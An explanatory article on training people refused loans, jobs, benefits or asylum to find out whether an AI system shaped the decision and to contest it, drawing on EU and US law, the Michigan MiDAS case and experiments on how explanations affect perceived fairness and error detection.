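# Training affected people to detect and contest consequential AI decisions

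## What the training has to achieve

Banks, landlords, employers, insurers, hospitals, schools and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who gets a loan, a flat, a job, a treatment or a benefit. Some of these decisions are wrong, and often only the person refused has both a motive to object and the facts to support an objection. Training affected people, meaning those the decision is about rather than the caseworkers or loan officers who use the system, to detect and contest such decisions involves teaching them or their advisers three skills. They learn to find out whether an AI system was involved, judge whether there is reason to doubt the result, and bring a challenge that a reviewer can act on.

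### How AI enters a decision

A consequential AI decision is one that an AI system made or influenced and that materially affects a person's life. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers such decisions in seven domains: education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. The law applies when a system's output "materially influences" the decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring, ranking or recommending. Companies must comply from 1 January 2027, according to the legislature's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

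Some decisions are fully automated. Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to accuse benefit claimants of fraud and impose penalties. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) covers 40,195 fraud findings that the program made between October 2013 and August 2015 without an investigator and that nobody appealed. On review, staff reversed 85% of them. Most of the people cleared had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. MiDAS was a conventional program, very different from a modern language model.

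In other cases, the system supplies a score and another organisation acts on it. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes an Austrian mobile phone operator that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit rating by Dun & Bradstreet. The court had already ruled that credit scoring can itself count as automated decision-making under European data protection law, according to the National Law Review's *CJEU Rules that GDPR Prohibition on Automated Decision-Making Applies to Credit Scoring* (2023).

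Software can also rank or filter applicants, so that no human looks at some of them. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (Hale, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which a job applicant alleges that Workday's screening software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him. The court has not yet decided whether it did.

An AI's influence on a decision is hardest to see when a person works from a draft or summary it produced. The UK Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers a tool that summarises asylum interview transcripts for the official who decides the claim. Specialists found 9% of the summaries inaccurate or incomplete and withdrew them before officials could use them, so the evaluators' finding of no effect on decision quality applies only to the summaries that remained. All asylum caseworkers have had the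 tool since April 2026. In *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, campaigners at Open Rights Group found that Home Office experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries it generated between April and July, and that officials do not tell claimants about the tool. Colorado's lawmakers exempted systems that merely summarise information for a human reviewer. The definition used here includes them, because a summary that omits a fact can change the decision, just as a low score can.

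### Contesting and recourse

Contesting a decision means arguing, through a complaint, appeal or lawsuit, that it was wrong and that the deciding body should change it. A person seeking recourse instead accepts the decision as correct and changes her circumstances to get a better one next time. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, illustrate the difference with a loan. Someone seeking recourse agrees that she would probably have defaulted, and pays off other debts until she would repay the loan and the bank predicts that she will. Someone contesting maintains that she would have repaid all along, and looks for evidence that leads the bank to correct its decision.

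Many explanations of AI decisions advise people on what to change. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, report the objection that such advice presumes the decision was correct, when it may rest on faulty or incomplete data. For example, a lender might refuse a borrower because her credit file contains a stranger's unpaid debt. A course that teaches her how to raise her score would have her work to offset the error instead of contesting it.

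Any measure of the training's success depends on what counts as a wrong decision, and Freiesleben and colleagues separate two senses. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so a refusal is wrong in the first sense if the applicant would have repaid. But the bank can only estimate the probability of repayment from what it knows about her, and lend when that probability exceeds a threshold it has chosen. Its own policy therefore requires it to lend if p(x) > τ, where x is her true circumstances, p(x) is the true probability of repayment given those circumstances, and τ is the threshold. In practice, the bank applies an estimated probability to recorded data, and either the estimate or the record may be inaccurate. A refusal is wrong in the second sense when these errors lead the bank to refuse an applicant whose p(x) exceeds τ.

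A decision can follow the decision-maker's policy and still be wrong about the person. If a bank lends only to applicants whose probability of repaying is above 0.90, it correctly applies its policy when it refuses someone whose true probability is 0.85, although she would most likely have repaid. Nobody observes whether a refused borrower would have repaid. Tests of whether trainees can spot wrong decisions will therefore mostly have to use errors against the decision-maker's own policy, where an examiner can establish the right answer. People may also contest the policy or the whole system. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley describes such a case in *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026). South Africa's High Court held the automated vetting of applicants for a relief grant unconstitutional, and the government has appealed.

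### The steps from a wrong decision to a remedy

Lyons and colleagues modelled what an organisation must provide if people are to contest its AI decisions: notice of the decision, notice of the right to contest it, an explanation, a channel for the challenge, and a review. Supplying these is only half of the matter. People must also be "competent to contest", as a group of ethicists and legal scholars in Germany put it in *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025). Seen from the affected person's side, the path has six steps:

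1. know that AI was involved;
2. judge whether the decision is doubtful;
3. find grounds for a challenge;
4. file it;
5. get a real review;
6. get a remedy.

Michigan's records show people dropping out at different points on this path. A claimant named Vela told Michigan Public (2022) that the agency had sent his notice to the wrong address, found him in default when he did not reply, claimed more than $25,000 and began to garnish his wages. He never saw a decision that he could question. Others could have found good grounds to contest a decision if they had known where to look. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) traces 72% of one batch of reversals to the averaging of quarterly wages, an error that a claimant with weekly pay slips could have exposed.

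Filing a challenge also takes stamina. *'I just wanted to give up'* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026) describes how Michigan denied Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities, to Marie Noon, a former bank manager who qualified for it. The cause was an ordinary IT error, not AI, and she had to push for months before the state corrected it. Claimants who sued Michigan over MiDAS in 2015 waited seven years for a settlement (Michigan Attorney General, *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud*, 2022).

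Knowing that AI was involved is the only step a person can sometimes skip. A claimant with pay slips could have won a MiDAS appeal while believing that a clerk had made the mistake. Knowing still helps people look for typical machine errors and use rights that apply only to decisions involving AI. Under Colorado's new law, for example, people have the right to ask for human review only if an AI system materially influenced the decision.

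Losses compound from one step to the next. In an invented example, 1,000 people have each received a wrong decision, and between 50% and 60% of those still in the process get through each step.

| Step | Share who get through | People remaining out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Know that AI was involved | 60% | 600 |
| Judge the decision doubtful | 50% | 300 |
| Find grounds | 60% | 180 |
| File | 50% | 90 |
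| Get a real review | 60% | 54 |
| Get a remedy | 50% | 27 |

No single step looks disastrous, yet 27 people in 1,000 end up with a remedy. If a course raised the share who judge the decision doubtful from 50% to 80%, which would be a striking result in a classroom test, that number would rise to 43. Even a course that got everyone through the first four steps would raise it only to 300, because the deciding body controls the review and the remedy.

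The multiplication is also only valid if the later shares stay the same when more people reach those steps, and they may well not. People who file only because a course encouraged them may have weaker cases or less patience than those who would have filed anyway, and a reviewer with twice the caseload may examine each case less closely. Few studies seem to follow trained people through to the outcome of a real AI decision, so a finding about one step is evidence only about that step, and claims about the other steps need separate arguments.

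### More objections or better ones

To judge whether a course has taught people which decisions to challenge, an evaluator needs to know what share of wrong decisions they challenge and what share of right decisions they challenge. Psychologists call these the hit rate (H) and the false-alarm rate (F) in signal detection theory, a method for studying how people pick out a signal from noise. Counting objections alone is misleading because a course could double the number by telling everyone to object to everything.

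The theory pictures each decision as producing some amount of doubt in the person who receives it. Wrong decisions produce more doubt on average than right ones, but the two bell curves overlap. The person objects when her doubt passes a certain level. Two separate things then determine what she does. One is how far apart the curves lie, which is her sensitivity: how well she tells wrong decisions from right ones. The other is where she sets the level, which is her readiness to challenge. Sensitivity has a standard measure, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), and a University of Birmingham teaching handout gives the formula:

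d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, larger shares become positive and smaller ones negative. A d′ of 0 means people challenge right and wrong decisions equally often. A separate measure of readiness to challenge, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], is positive when people lean towards keeping quiet and negative when they lean towards objecting.

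In an invented example, people challenge 40% of wrong decisions and 10% of right ones before a course. Since z(0.40) is −0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28, their sensitivity, d′, is about 1.03. After the course they challenge 70% of wrong decisions and 35% of right ones, so d′ is 0.52 + 0.39, or about 0.91. They object far more, and their criterion, c, has dropped from 0.77 to −0.07, but they tell right from wrong no better than before. If they had become more willing to object but kept their old sensitivity, they would have challenged about 74% of wrong decisions when challenging 35% of right ones. The online textbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* gives an Excel formula for d′, which for the first pair of rates is =NORMINV(0.4,0,1)-NORMINV(0.1,0,1).

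The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion about whether a course worked. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate makes this course look successful, because the gap has grown from 30 points to 35. The increase comes from people who were very reluctant to object becoming more even-handed, which raises the raw score without any gain in discernment. A course would have produced learning if it raised the hit rate to 70% and left false alarms at 10%, bringing d′ to about 1.81.

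Such a course aims to teach calibrated trust, which means accepting AI outputs when they are right and doubting them when they are wrong. Accepting a wrong output is over-reliance. A person can avoid over-reliance by rejecting every output, but her trust is then no better calibrated, because she also rejects the outputs that are right.

### When objecting more is still a gain

A course that only makes people bolder can still be worth running, depending on how many decisions are wrong, how much time and money an objection takes, and what happens to it. At the invented rates above, people facing 1,000 decisions, 200 of them wrong, would bring 160 challenges before the course, half of them justified. After the course they would bring 420, a third of them justified. The course therefore adds 60 justified challenges and 200 unjustified ones.

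Suppose that each challenge costs €100 in everyone's time, that an uncorrected error costs the person €2,000, and that reviewers correct half of the wrong decisions that reach them. The 260 extra challenges cost €26,000 and recover €60,000. If reviewers correct only one error in ten, the challenges recover just €12,000 and the course does net harm. It also does net harm if reviewers correct half the errors but only 20 of the 1,000 decisions are wrong, because the 251 extra challenges then cost €25,100 and recover €6,000. These figures leave out other effects, such as the weeks of false hope an unfounded appeal can give a worried person and the longer queue for others.

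Michigan is at the opposite extreme. Of the 62,784 fraud findings that nobody appealed, staff reversed 85% of those the program had settled alone and 44% of the 22,589 that an investigator had also handled, or roughly 44,000 in total. People appealed only 4,955 cases in the same period, so even if all of those findings were wrong too, claimants had challenged at most about one wrong finding in ten. Some, like Vela, never saw the notice, and no training in judgement would have helped them. For the rest, "always appeal" would have been good advice, since 85% of challenges to the program's own findings would have had merit. A trainer could not have known this at the time, because the error rate came to light only when the agency reviewed its own files.

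## Finding out whether AI influenced a decision

Someone who receives a refusal can look for signs of AI in the letter or ask the organisation that sent it. Asking is more reliable, because an AI score can decide a case without leaving any trace in the letter. Trainees therefore need a short routine for reading the letter, looking up information and asking the organisation, and some knowledge of the laws that require organisations to answer.

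### The routine

1. Read the notice. Write down its date, the reference number, the stated reasons and the deadline for an appeal. Mark any mention of a score, rating, profile, risk category or outside data supplier.
2. Look for a public register of algorithms and for the organisation's privacy policy, AI policy or hiring page.
3. Ask the organisation in writing whether software played any part, what it produced, what data it held and who decided.
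4. If the reply names an outside supplier, send that company the same questions. If no reply comes, complain to the data protection authority or another regulator.

Meeting the appeal deadline comes first. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, an organisation has one month to answer a request and can add two more if the request is complex. Many appeal periods end sooner. A trainee should therefore file the challenge on time, state that further grounds will follow, and send the questions about AI use the same day.

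Checking a register of algorithms is quick but yields limited information. The Netherlands and the United Kingdom both publish registers of algorithms that public bodies use. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, requires a central database of systems in sensitive fields such as schools and the management of workers. *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* (Henning, 2026) reports that the European Commission will not open the database until the second half of 2027. Providers will also have to enter less information than lawmakers first planned, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*. An entry can show that an agency owns a system and what the system is for, which helps people word their questions. It cannot show that the agency used the system on a particular file, and a missing entry is very weak evidence that the agency did not use AI.

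### A model request

The letter below is for someone in the EU. She fills in the square brackets.

> On [date] you refused my application for [product or service], reference [number]. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, please send me (1) the name and supplier of any software that scored, ranked, filtered, summarised or made a recommendation about my case; (2) everything it produced about me, including any score, category or summary; (3) the personal data it used, where the data came from and how they affected the result; (4) the changes in my data that would have led to a different result; and (5) the role of the person who made the final decision, and the information that person had when deciding. If you believe a trade secret prevents a full answer, please tell me and give the information to the data protection authority. Please reply within one month.

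The list of verbs in the first question prevents an evasive answer. If the letter asked only about "automated decision-making", a bank could truthfully answer that it does none, because an employee looked at the score before entering the decision. The question about summaries would cover a tool like the Home Office's asylum summariser.

Under the GDPR, the organisation must hand over the personal data it holds about the person, including any score or summary, and any information it has about where the data came from. It is clearly required to explain the logic of a decision only when the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it may decline to describe what an official saw on screen. In the United States, the letter should instead ask for the specific reasons for the refusal and the name of any agency that supplied a report or score.

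Without guidance, people may ask questions that don't directly help them challenge a decision. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people with little technical knowledge, recruited from a job agency and an apartment complex whose residents were mostly retired. Each heard about either an algorithm that predicts job seekers' employment prospects or a health wristband for elderly care, and had to decide whether an institution should adopt it. They could question a researcher for 15 minutes unaided and for another 15 with a printed bank of questions. Participants who saw high risks wanted to know why anyone was deploying the system, and those who saw low risks asked how it worked. To challenge a decision, people need to ask what the system produced about them, and neither interest leads directly to that question.

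Participants grew more confident after getting the answers, but some had trouble finding the information they needed or judging whether they had understood it. The study had no comparison group, and its participants were considering whether a system should be adopted, not contesting a refusal of their own. It still supports giving trainees a finished letter and having a second person read the reply.

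### European law in December 2026

The GDPR is the most useful law for this purpose, and its rights already apply. An organisation that makes fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects must disclose this when it collects the data, and again on request. In the Austrian phone customer's case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an organisation must explain a decision by describing the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Sending the person the algorithm does not satisfy this duty. It may be appropriate to tell them how far different data would have changed the result, so the model letter asks for this.

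The court also limited the trade-secret defence. A company that relies on it must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. National law may not set a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that people in the EU already have some legal rights to the evidence they need to contest a decision.

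These rules can still apply to a decision that a human has signed. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to explain automated decisions to dismiss drivers, after finding that its staff had played little more than a symbolic part in them. The drivers had first requested their own data, a tactic that Turki's *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026) mentions in its report on a trade union institute's study of the GDPR's future.

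The European Commission has proposed letting organisations refuse, delay or charge for access requests that they consider abusive or excessive, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups. EDRi also objects that the proposal turns a ban on automated decisions, with limited exceptions, into a permission with conditions. An early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the changes on automated decisions (EDRi, *Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and must now negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The existing rights stand until those negotiations finish, but they may then change, so a course handout on access requests should be dated.

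Under Article 26(11) of the AI Act, organisations that use a "high-risk" system to make or help make decisions about people will have to tell them. High-risk systems include many used for hiring, credit scoring and insurance. The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed the block of rules that contains it to 2 December 2027.

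Even then, the duty will not cover every system. A system on the market before that date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but a private lender that keeps an unchanged scoring tool could stay outside the duty indefinitely. Trainers can find the dates on one sheet in the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

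Article 86 of the AI Act contains another right, but its status is unclear. A consumer manual from Austria's Sozialministerium (2025) gave its starting date as 2 August 2026. When an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects someone, the right entitles that person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision does not have to be fully automated (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*), so the right would help someone whose bank insists that an employee decided.

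Lawmakers did not postpone Article 86, so on one reading people can use it already. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. On a stricter reading, the right therefore covers no systems until then. A requester can cite Article 86 as a second basis, but the letter should rely mainly on the GDPR. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already grant the same explanation.

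The transparency duties that did start on 2 August 2026 have little bearing on refusals. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) stresses that they bind companies whether or not a system is high-risk. The law firm Reed Smith lists them as covering chatbots, synthetic content, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, deepfakes, and text on matters of public interest. An applicant who chats with a bot should learn that it is a bot, but nothing in that list requires a landlord to reveal that software ranked the applicants.

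### American law in December 2026

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. Federal law entitles people to reasons for some refusals, and a few states and cities also require notices about automated tools.

| Rule | What the person receives | What she may still not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (lending) | The main reasons for a refusal, in the notice or on request | Whether an AI system produced the decision |
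| Fair Credit Reporting Act (credit, insurance, jobs, rentals) | Notice that a report contributed to the refusal, the agency's name, any credit score used, and a free copy of the report if she asks within 60 days | How the organisation weighed the report |
| New York City Local Law 144 (hiring and promotion) | Notice at least ten business days before an employer uses an automated screening tool, and a published summary of a bias audit | Anything about tools that the employer considers outside the law |
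| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended from January 2026 (employment) | Notice that the employer uses AI in decisions such as hiring or dismissal | How the AI assessed her |

The federal adverse-action notice is often the best lead people in the US have. If it names a reporting agency, they can order the report and check it for someone else's debts, whether or not anyone admits to using AI. The notice helps much less when software has filtered a job application by reading the CV.

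Colorado's new law, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, will require disclosures about adverse outcomes that automated technology has affected. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) quotes a definition that covers refusals and also a materially worse price, cost or other term, so a tenant who gets the flat at a higher deposit could qualify. The start date depends on the state's attorney general finishing the detailed rules in time. A lawsuit by Elon Musk's company x.AI could also delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The law will cover only decisions made from the start date onwards, so advisers cannot rely on it for earlier refusals.

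### How often organisations disclose

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) is a rare measurement of whether employers tell applicants about automated tools. For the study, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents that New York City's law on these tools requires. They found 18 published audits (about 5% of employers) and 13 notices to applicants (about 3%).

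These shares don't measure how many employers break the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer without a notice may use no such tool, may have concluded that its tool falls outside the law, or may be ignoring the law, and outsiders cannot tell which. Official enforcement has not resolved this. When New York State's comptroller audited the city's work in 2025, the city had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found 17 possible cases among the same companies.

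Public bodies have also been slow to disclose their use of AI. The Guardian reported in November 2024 that no Whitehall department had registered an AI system since the British government declared its register mandatory, though departments have added records since. The Austrian phone customer won a final judgment that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law by failing to give him meaningful information about the logic of his rating, or an adequate reason for withholding it. He then had to go back to court to enforce the judgment, and that court asked the Court of Justice what the company had to do.

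Trainees should treat a missing notice as very weak evidence that no AI was used. In a hypothetical example, half of employers use an AI screening tool, and one in ten of those discloses it. An applicant who finds no notice should lower her estimate of the chance that the employer uses such a tool from 50% to about 47%.

### Recognising AI without asking

If organisations don't say whether they used AI, a course might try to teach people to spot it themselves. Researchers have tested this for text and images, but few seem to have tested whether people can tell an AI's decision from a human's.

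How well people can detect AI-written text depends on who is reading. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, showed 4,600 people self-descriptions of the kind found in job, accommodation and dating profiles. The participants could not tell which ones a language model had written. They relied on misleading cues, such as first-person pronouns or talk of family, which they took as signs of a human author. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, had five heavy users vote on each of 300 articles, and the majority was wrong only once. However, those readers had acquired the skill through long use, and full-length articles offer far more evidence than a two-paragraph refusal.

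The closest thing to a test of a short course comes from a study of images. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) recruited 1,200 people in the United States and randomly assigned them to a control group or one of five brief lessons. Each person then judged 15 images, ten of them AI-generated. After exclusions, 1,112 people remained.

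| Lesson | AI-generated images recognised | Real images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 84.0% |
| Written tips on typical errors | 68.8% | 83.0% |
| The same tips with example images | 74.3% | 80.0% |
| A game of finding the error | 65.7% | 81.4% |
| Ten practice rounds with right-or-wrong feedback | 60.0% | 84.3% |
| An explanation of how image generators work | 64.5% | 84.0% |

Only the two sets of tips produced statistically significant gains in recognising AI-generated images. Practice with feedback but no explanation produced no measurable gain, nor did background knowledge of the technology. Trainers might therefore choose to show annotated examples and cut the lecture on how AI works, though the lessons were short and were about images.

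The gain of 13 percentage points from tips with examples also overstates what people learned. The group that received the tips called 20% of real images fake, against 16% in the control group. Sensitivity (d′), the standard measure of how well people tell fake images from real ones, rose from about 1.28 to 1.49, as calculated here from the group averages. If people had only become more willing to call images fake, they would have caught about 67% of the AI-generated images instead of 74%, so about half of the gain came from extra suspicion. The paper reports that trust in real images held up, but its test was inconclusive and could not exclude a loss of up to nine points.

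Two weeks later, 764 participants judged a new set of images. The group that had seen examples recognised 68.4% of the AI-generated ones, against 63.5% for the control group, a difference that was no longer statistically significant. Because fewer people took part in this round, the trial could have missed a small lasting benefit.

### Why a letter reveals so little

Unlike an AI-generated picture, which can contain flaws such as a merged hand or an impossible reflection, a decision letter usually doesn't show whether AI was involved in the decision. The software that shaped the decision need not have written the letter, so even a reader who always recognised AI prose could be misled. They would miss the AI if a lender used a model to refuse an applicant and then sent the same form letter it sent in 1995. They would wrongly suspect AI if an official reached a decision unaided and then asked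 a chatbot to make the letter politer.

The odds that AI was involved in a decision, after someone sees a possible sign of it, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the chance of seeing the sign if AI was involved, divided by the chance of seeing it if not. If an organisation sends identical letters whether or not it used AI, the ratio for any feature of the wording is 1. The wording then doesn't change the odds, and no training can help people tell from it whether AI was involved.

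Speed is better evidence, though a fast refusal is stronger evidence of automation than a slow one is of human review. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of automated refusals arrive within a minute and only 1% of human ones do. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely and was refused within a minute can be about 98% sure that the process was automated. If her refusal took a week, her estimate falls only to 29%, because 40% of automated refusals also take longer than a minute. Many organisations wait before sending them. Even a fast refusal could come from a simple rule, such as a minimum age, with no AI model involved.

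An explicit mention of a score or rating is the strongest clue in most letters, because the person can request it by name. The other signs are best treated as reasons to send the questions sooner, not as grounds for appeal. An appeal that attacks an algorithm nobody used wastes the reviewer's attention and damages the person's credibility. A person who wrongly concludes that no AI was involved may never invoke the rights that would have given her the evidence. Sending one page of questions and waiting a month is worthwhile to avoid either mistake, provided the appeal itself is already on file.

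## How explanations can mislead the people who receive them

An organisation that answers a request for information usually gives some explanation of its decision. The explanation can make the person feel fairly treated, help her understand how the organisation reached the decision, or let her notice that the decision is wrong. She needs to notice errors to know whether to contest the decision, but many experiments measure only how fair a decision feels.

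Suppose a lender writes to an applicant that it refused her because her debts were too high for her income. She may feel respected to be given a reason, and she may understand the rule. But the debt may belong to a stranger with a similar name, and she will discover that only if the letter states the amount and she compares it with her own records. If she concludes from the letter's tone and logic that the refusal was right, she has drawn a misleading inference, a conclusion that an explanation invites but the evidence does not support.

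### Feeling fairly treated

Psychologists divide perceived fairness into several parts. Informational fairness is people's sense that they received honest and adequate information. Procedural fairness is their sense that the process was consistent, unbiased and open to correction.

*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) tested what makes algorithmic decisions seem fairer. Each of 267 online participants read one of 24 versions of a story about Kim, whose bank refuses a loan. In some versions, the bank explained how much each piece of Kim's information had counted and what changes would have led to approval. In some, an employee checked the cases in which the algorithm was unsure. Depending on the version, Kim could do nothing about the refusal, object and add information, or ask for a new person to decide. The loan was for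 either a house or a holiday.

The explanation strongly raised ratings of informational fairness, accounting for about 22% of the variation in them after the researchers set aside variation due to other factors. The option to contest raised ratings of procedural fairness, accounting for 14% by the same measure. Human oversight made no detectable difference, and the data were about seven times more likely if it had no effect than if it had one.

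Participants did not think Kim had much say in the process, even when Kim could contest the decision. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's voice at −1.84 on average when the bank allowed no challenge, −0.81 when Kim could object, and −0.65 when Kim could ask for a new decision-maker.

Participants could not tell whether the bank was right to refuse Kim, because the story did not give them enough information. Their ratings show what makes a refusal feel fair. A mistaken refusal, explained equally well, would presumably have received the same ratings.

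People will even give credit for an explanation with no content. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) showed 4,250 people in Germany three fictional refusal letters from public bodies, about an asylum seeker's request to move, a daycare place and a master's degree. Each letter was either signed by an official or stated that the decision was fully automated. Some letters gave no reasons, and the others gave one of four kinds. The table shows how much each kind raised perceived fairness on a seven-point scale, compared with no reasons.

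| Reason in the letter | Official decided | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| The decision followed the "applicable regulations" | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| The general criteria | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| The criteria, and what would have led to a different result | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| The criteria, and why this applicant failed to meet them | +0.82 | +1.22 |

The sentence about "applicable regulations" gives the applicant no information, since any agency would claim the same, yet it raised ratings. When an official refused the university place, it raised them about as much as reasons specific to the student did.

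Individual reasons also made automated decisions seem almost as fair as human ones. The gap in ratings was about 0.2 points with individual reasons and more than twice that without them. This gives agencies that make sound decisions a good reason to write better letters, but a personal letter can also remove the discomfort that might have led someone to question a wrong decision. In the daycare case, the individual reason was that the chosen centres had no free places, which a parent could not check from the letter.

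An explanation that cites a good purpose can have a similar effect. *Denied by an (Unexplainable) Algorithm* (2020) compares explanations of how an algorithm works with explanations of why an organisation uses it. In its experiments, participants perceived explanations of purpose as fair even when the algorithm pursued a fair goal by unfair means. For example, a landlord might write that its software protects all tenants from the cost of unpaid rent, while the software marks applicants down for their previous postcode. An applicant can agree with the goal and still have grounds to object to the method.

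How an organisation words its explanation seems to matter less when people see only one. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *‘It’s Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage’*, ran three studies in the United Kingdom with invented cases, such as refused loans and expensive car insurance. They compared four styles of explanation:

- a list of factors and the weight of each;
- the changes that would have reversed the result;
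- a similar past customer;
- statistics about people of the same age, sex or occupation.

In one experiment, 325 people each saw either one style of explanation throughout or no explanation, and the style made little difference to how just the decisions seemed. In another, 65 people saw four companies turn down the same customer, each with a different style of explanation. This time the style mattered, and participants judged the explanation that compared the customer with a similar past customer most harshly.

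Most refused applicants receive one letter and, like the 325 participants, have no other explanation to compare it with. Showing trainees several explanations of the same refusal might therefore help them see what each leaves out, though the experiment measured perceived justice, not the ability to find errors.

In interviews with 19 people, Binns and colleagues also saw that an explanation can distract people from whether a decision is correct. Some participants endorsed a refusal because the explanation told the applicant how to do better next time. One said of a refused borrower, "Which is the right thing to do—reject him, but give him alternatives." This kind of explanation, called a counterfactual explanation, names a change in the applicant's data that would have produced the opposite decision. It encourages applicants to seek recourse before asking whether the lender got their data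 right.

### Understanding the decision

People often judge their own understanding badly, so a course cannot rely on asking them whether an explanation was clear. Schmude and colleagues had interviewees rate their understanding of an AI system before and after half an hour of getting answers to their own questions. The ratings rose for four people, fell for six and stayed the same for most of the others, but nine became more confident in their decision about the system.

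A fall in self-rated understanding can be a sign of learning. One participant explained her lower rating by saying, "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it." People believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it, an error psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. By contrast, another participant justified a high rating by mentioning television programmes she had watched about AI.

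Some interviewees tried to get someone else to make the judgement for them. One job-seeker first asked the researcher whether he would have voted for the system himself. Asking a trusted person is often sensible, but it is risky when that person works for the organisation that made the decision.

Explanations may be most reassuring to the people least able to check them. Yurrita and colleagues found that the explanation of Kim's refusal raised perceived informational fairness most among people who knew little about AI, who had been the most dissatisfied without it. The result was weak, and the researchers had not planned the test in advance. Even if it holds, greater satisfaction does not show that people became better able to judge a refusal.

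Trainers can test understanding by asking trainees to read a refusal letter and name the recorded fact that would most likely overturn the decision if it were wrong. A trainee who can only repeat that the software "weighed many factors" does not understand the decision well enough to contest it.

### Noticing that the decision is wrong

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) tested whether explanations help people notice discrimination. The 350 participants, all online workers in the United States, acted as lenders. Each saw two sets of ten loan applicants, with an AI prediction of whether each applicant would repay on time, and made their own predictions.

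The researchers had trained the AI to favour men. In every set, it predicted that three of the five men would repay on time but only two of the five women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender, while others saw the applicant's university instead, which was sometimes a women's college. The university was a proxy, meaning data so closely linked to a protected characteristic that a system can discriminate without using the characteristic itself. Some participants also saw a chart of how much each piece of data had raised or lowered the prediction.

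When gender was visible, people who saw the chart were more likely to recognise that the AI was unfair. When only the university was visible, the chart made no difference to how fair they judged the AI to be. In both cases, people who saw the chart predicted that fewer women would repay than people who did not see it did, and even those who recognised the bias followed it more closely.

Participants' comments suggest why. Without the chart, they drew on their own opinions of the colleges, but with it, some adopted the AI's view. One wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". The chart gave them a respectable reason to make a biased prediction. Trust in the technology also played a part. Even after learning that the AI was biased, one person wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

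Before showing the second set of applicants, the researchers told everybody that the AI favoured men. They also told some of those who saw the applicants' universities which colleges were linked to women. Without the chart, this extra information made people more likely to call the AI unfair but did not make their own predictions fairer. With the chart, people who learned of both the bias and the link also gave women noticeably more favourable predictions than before.

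That improvement mostly undid harm caused by the chart. People who had both the chart and the disclosures recognised the bias more often than people who had neither, but their predictions were no fairer. The disclosures always came between the first and second sets, after participants had answered questions about fairness, so practice or those questions may explain part of the change.

Teaching trainees about specific proxies is still a reasonable use of course time. Goyal and colleagues mention postcode as a possible proxy for race and length of credit history as one for age. A refused applicant who knows this can ask why the lender used that information. But she usually sees only her own refusal, and cannot tell from one case whether the system treats a whole group worse.

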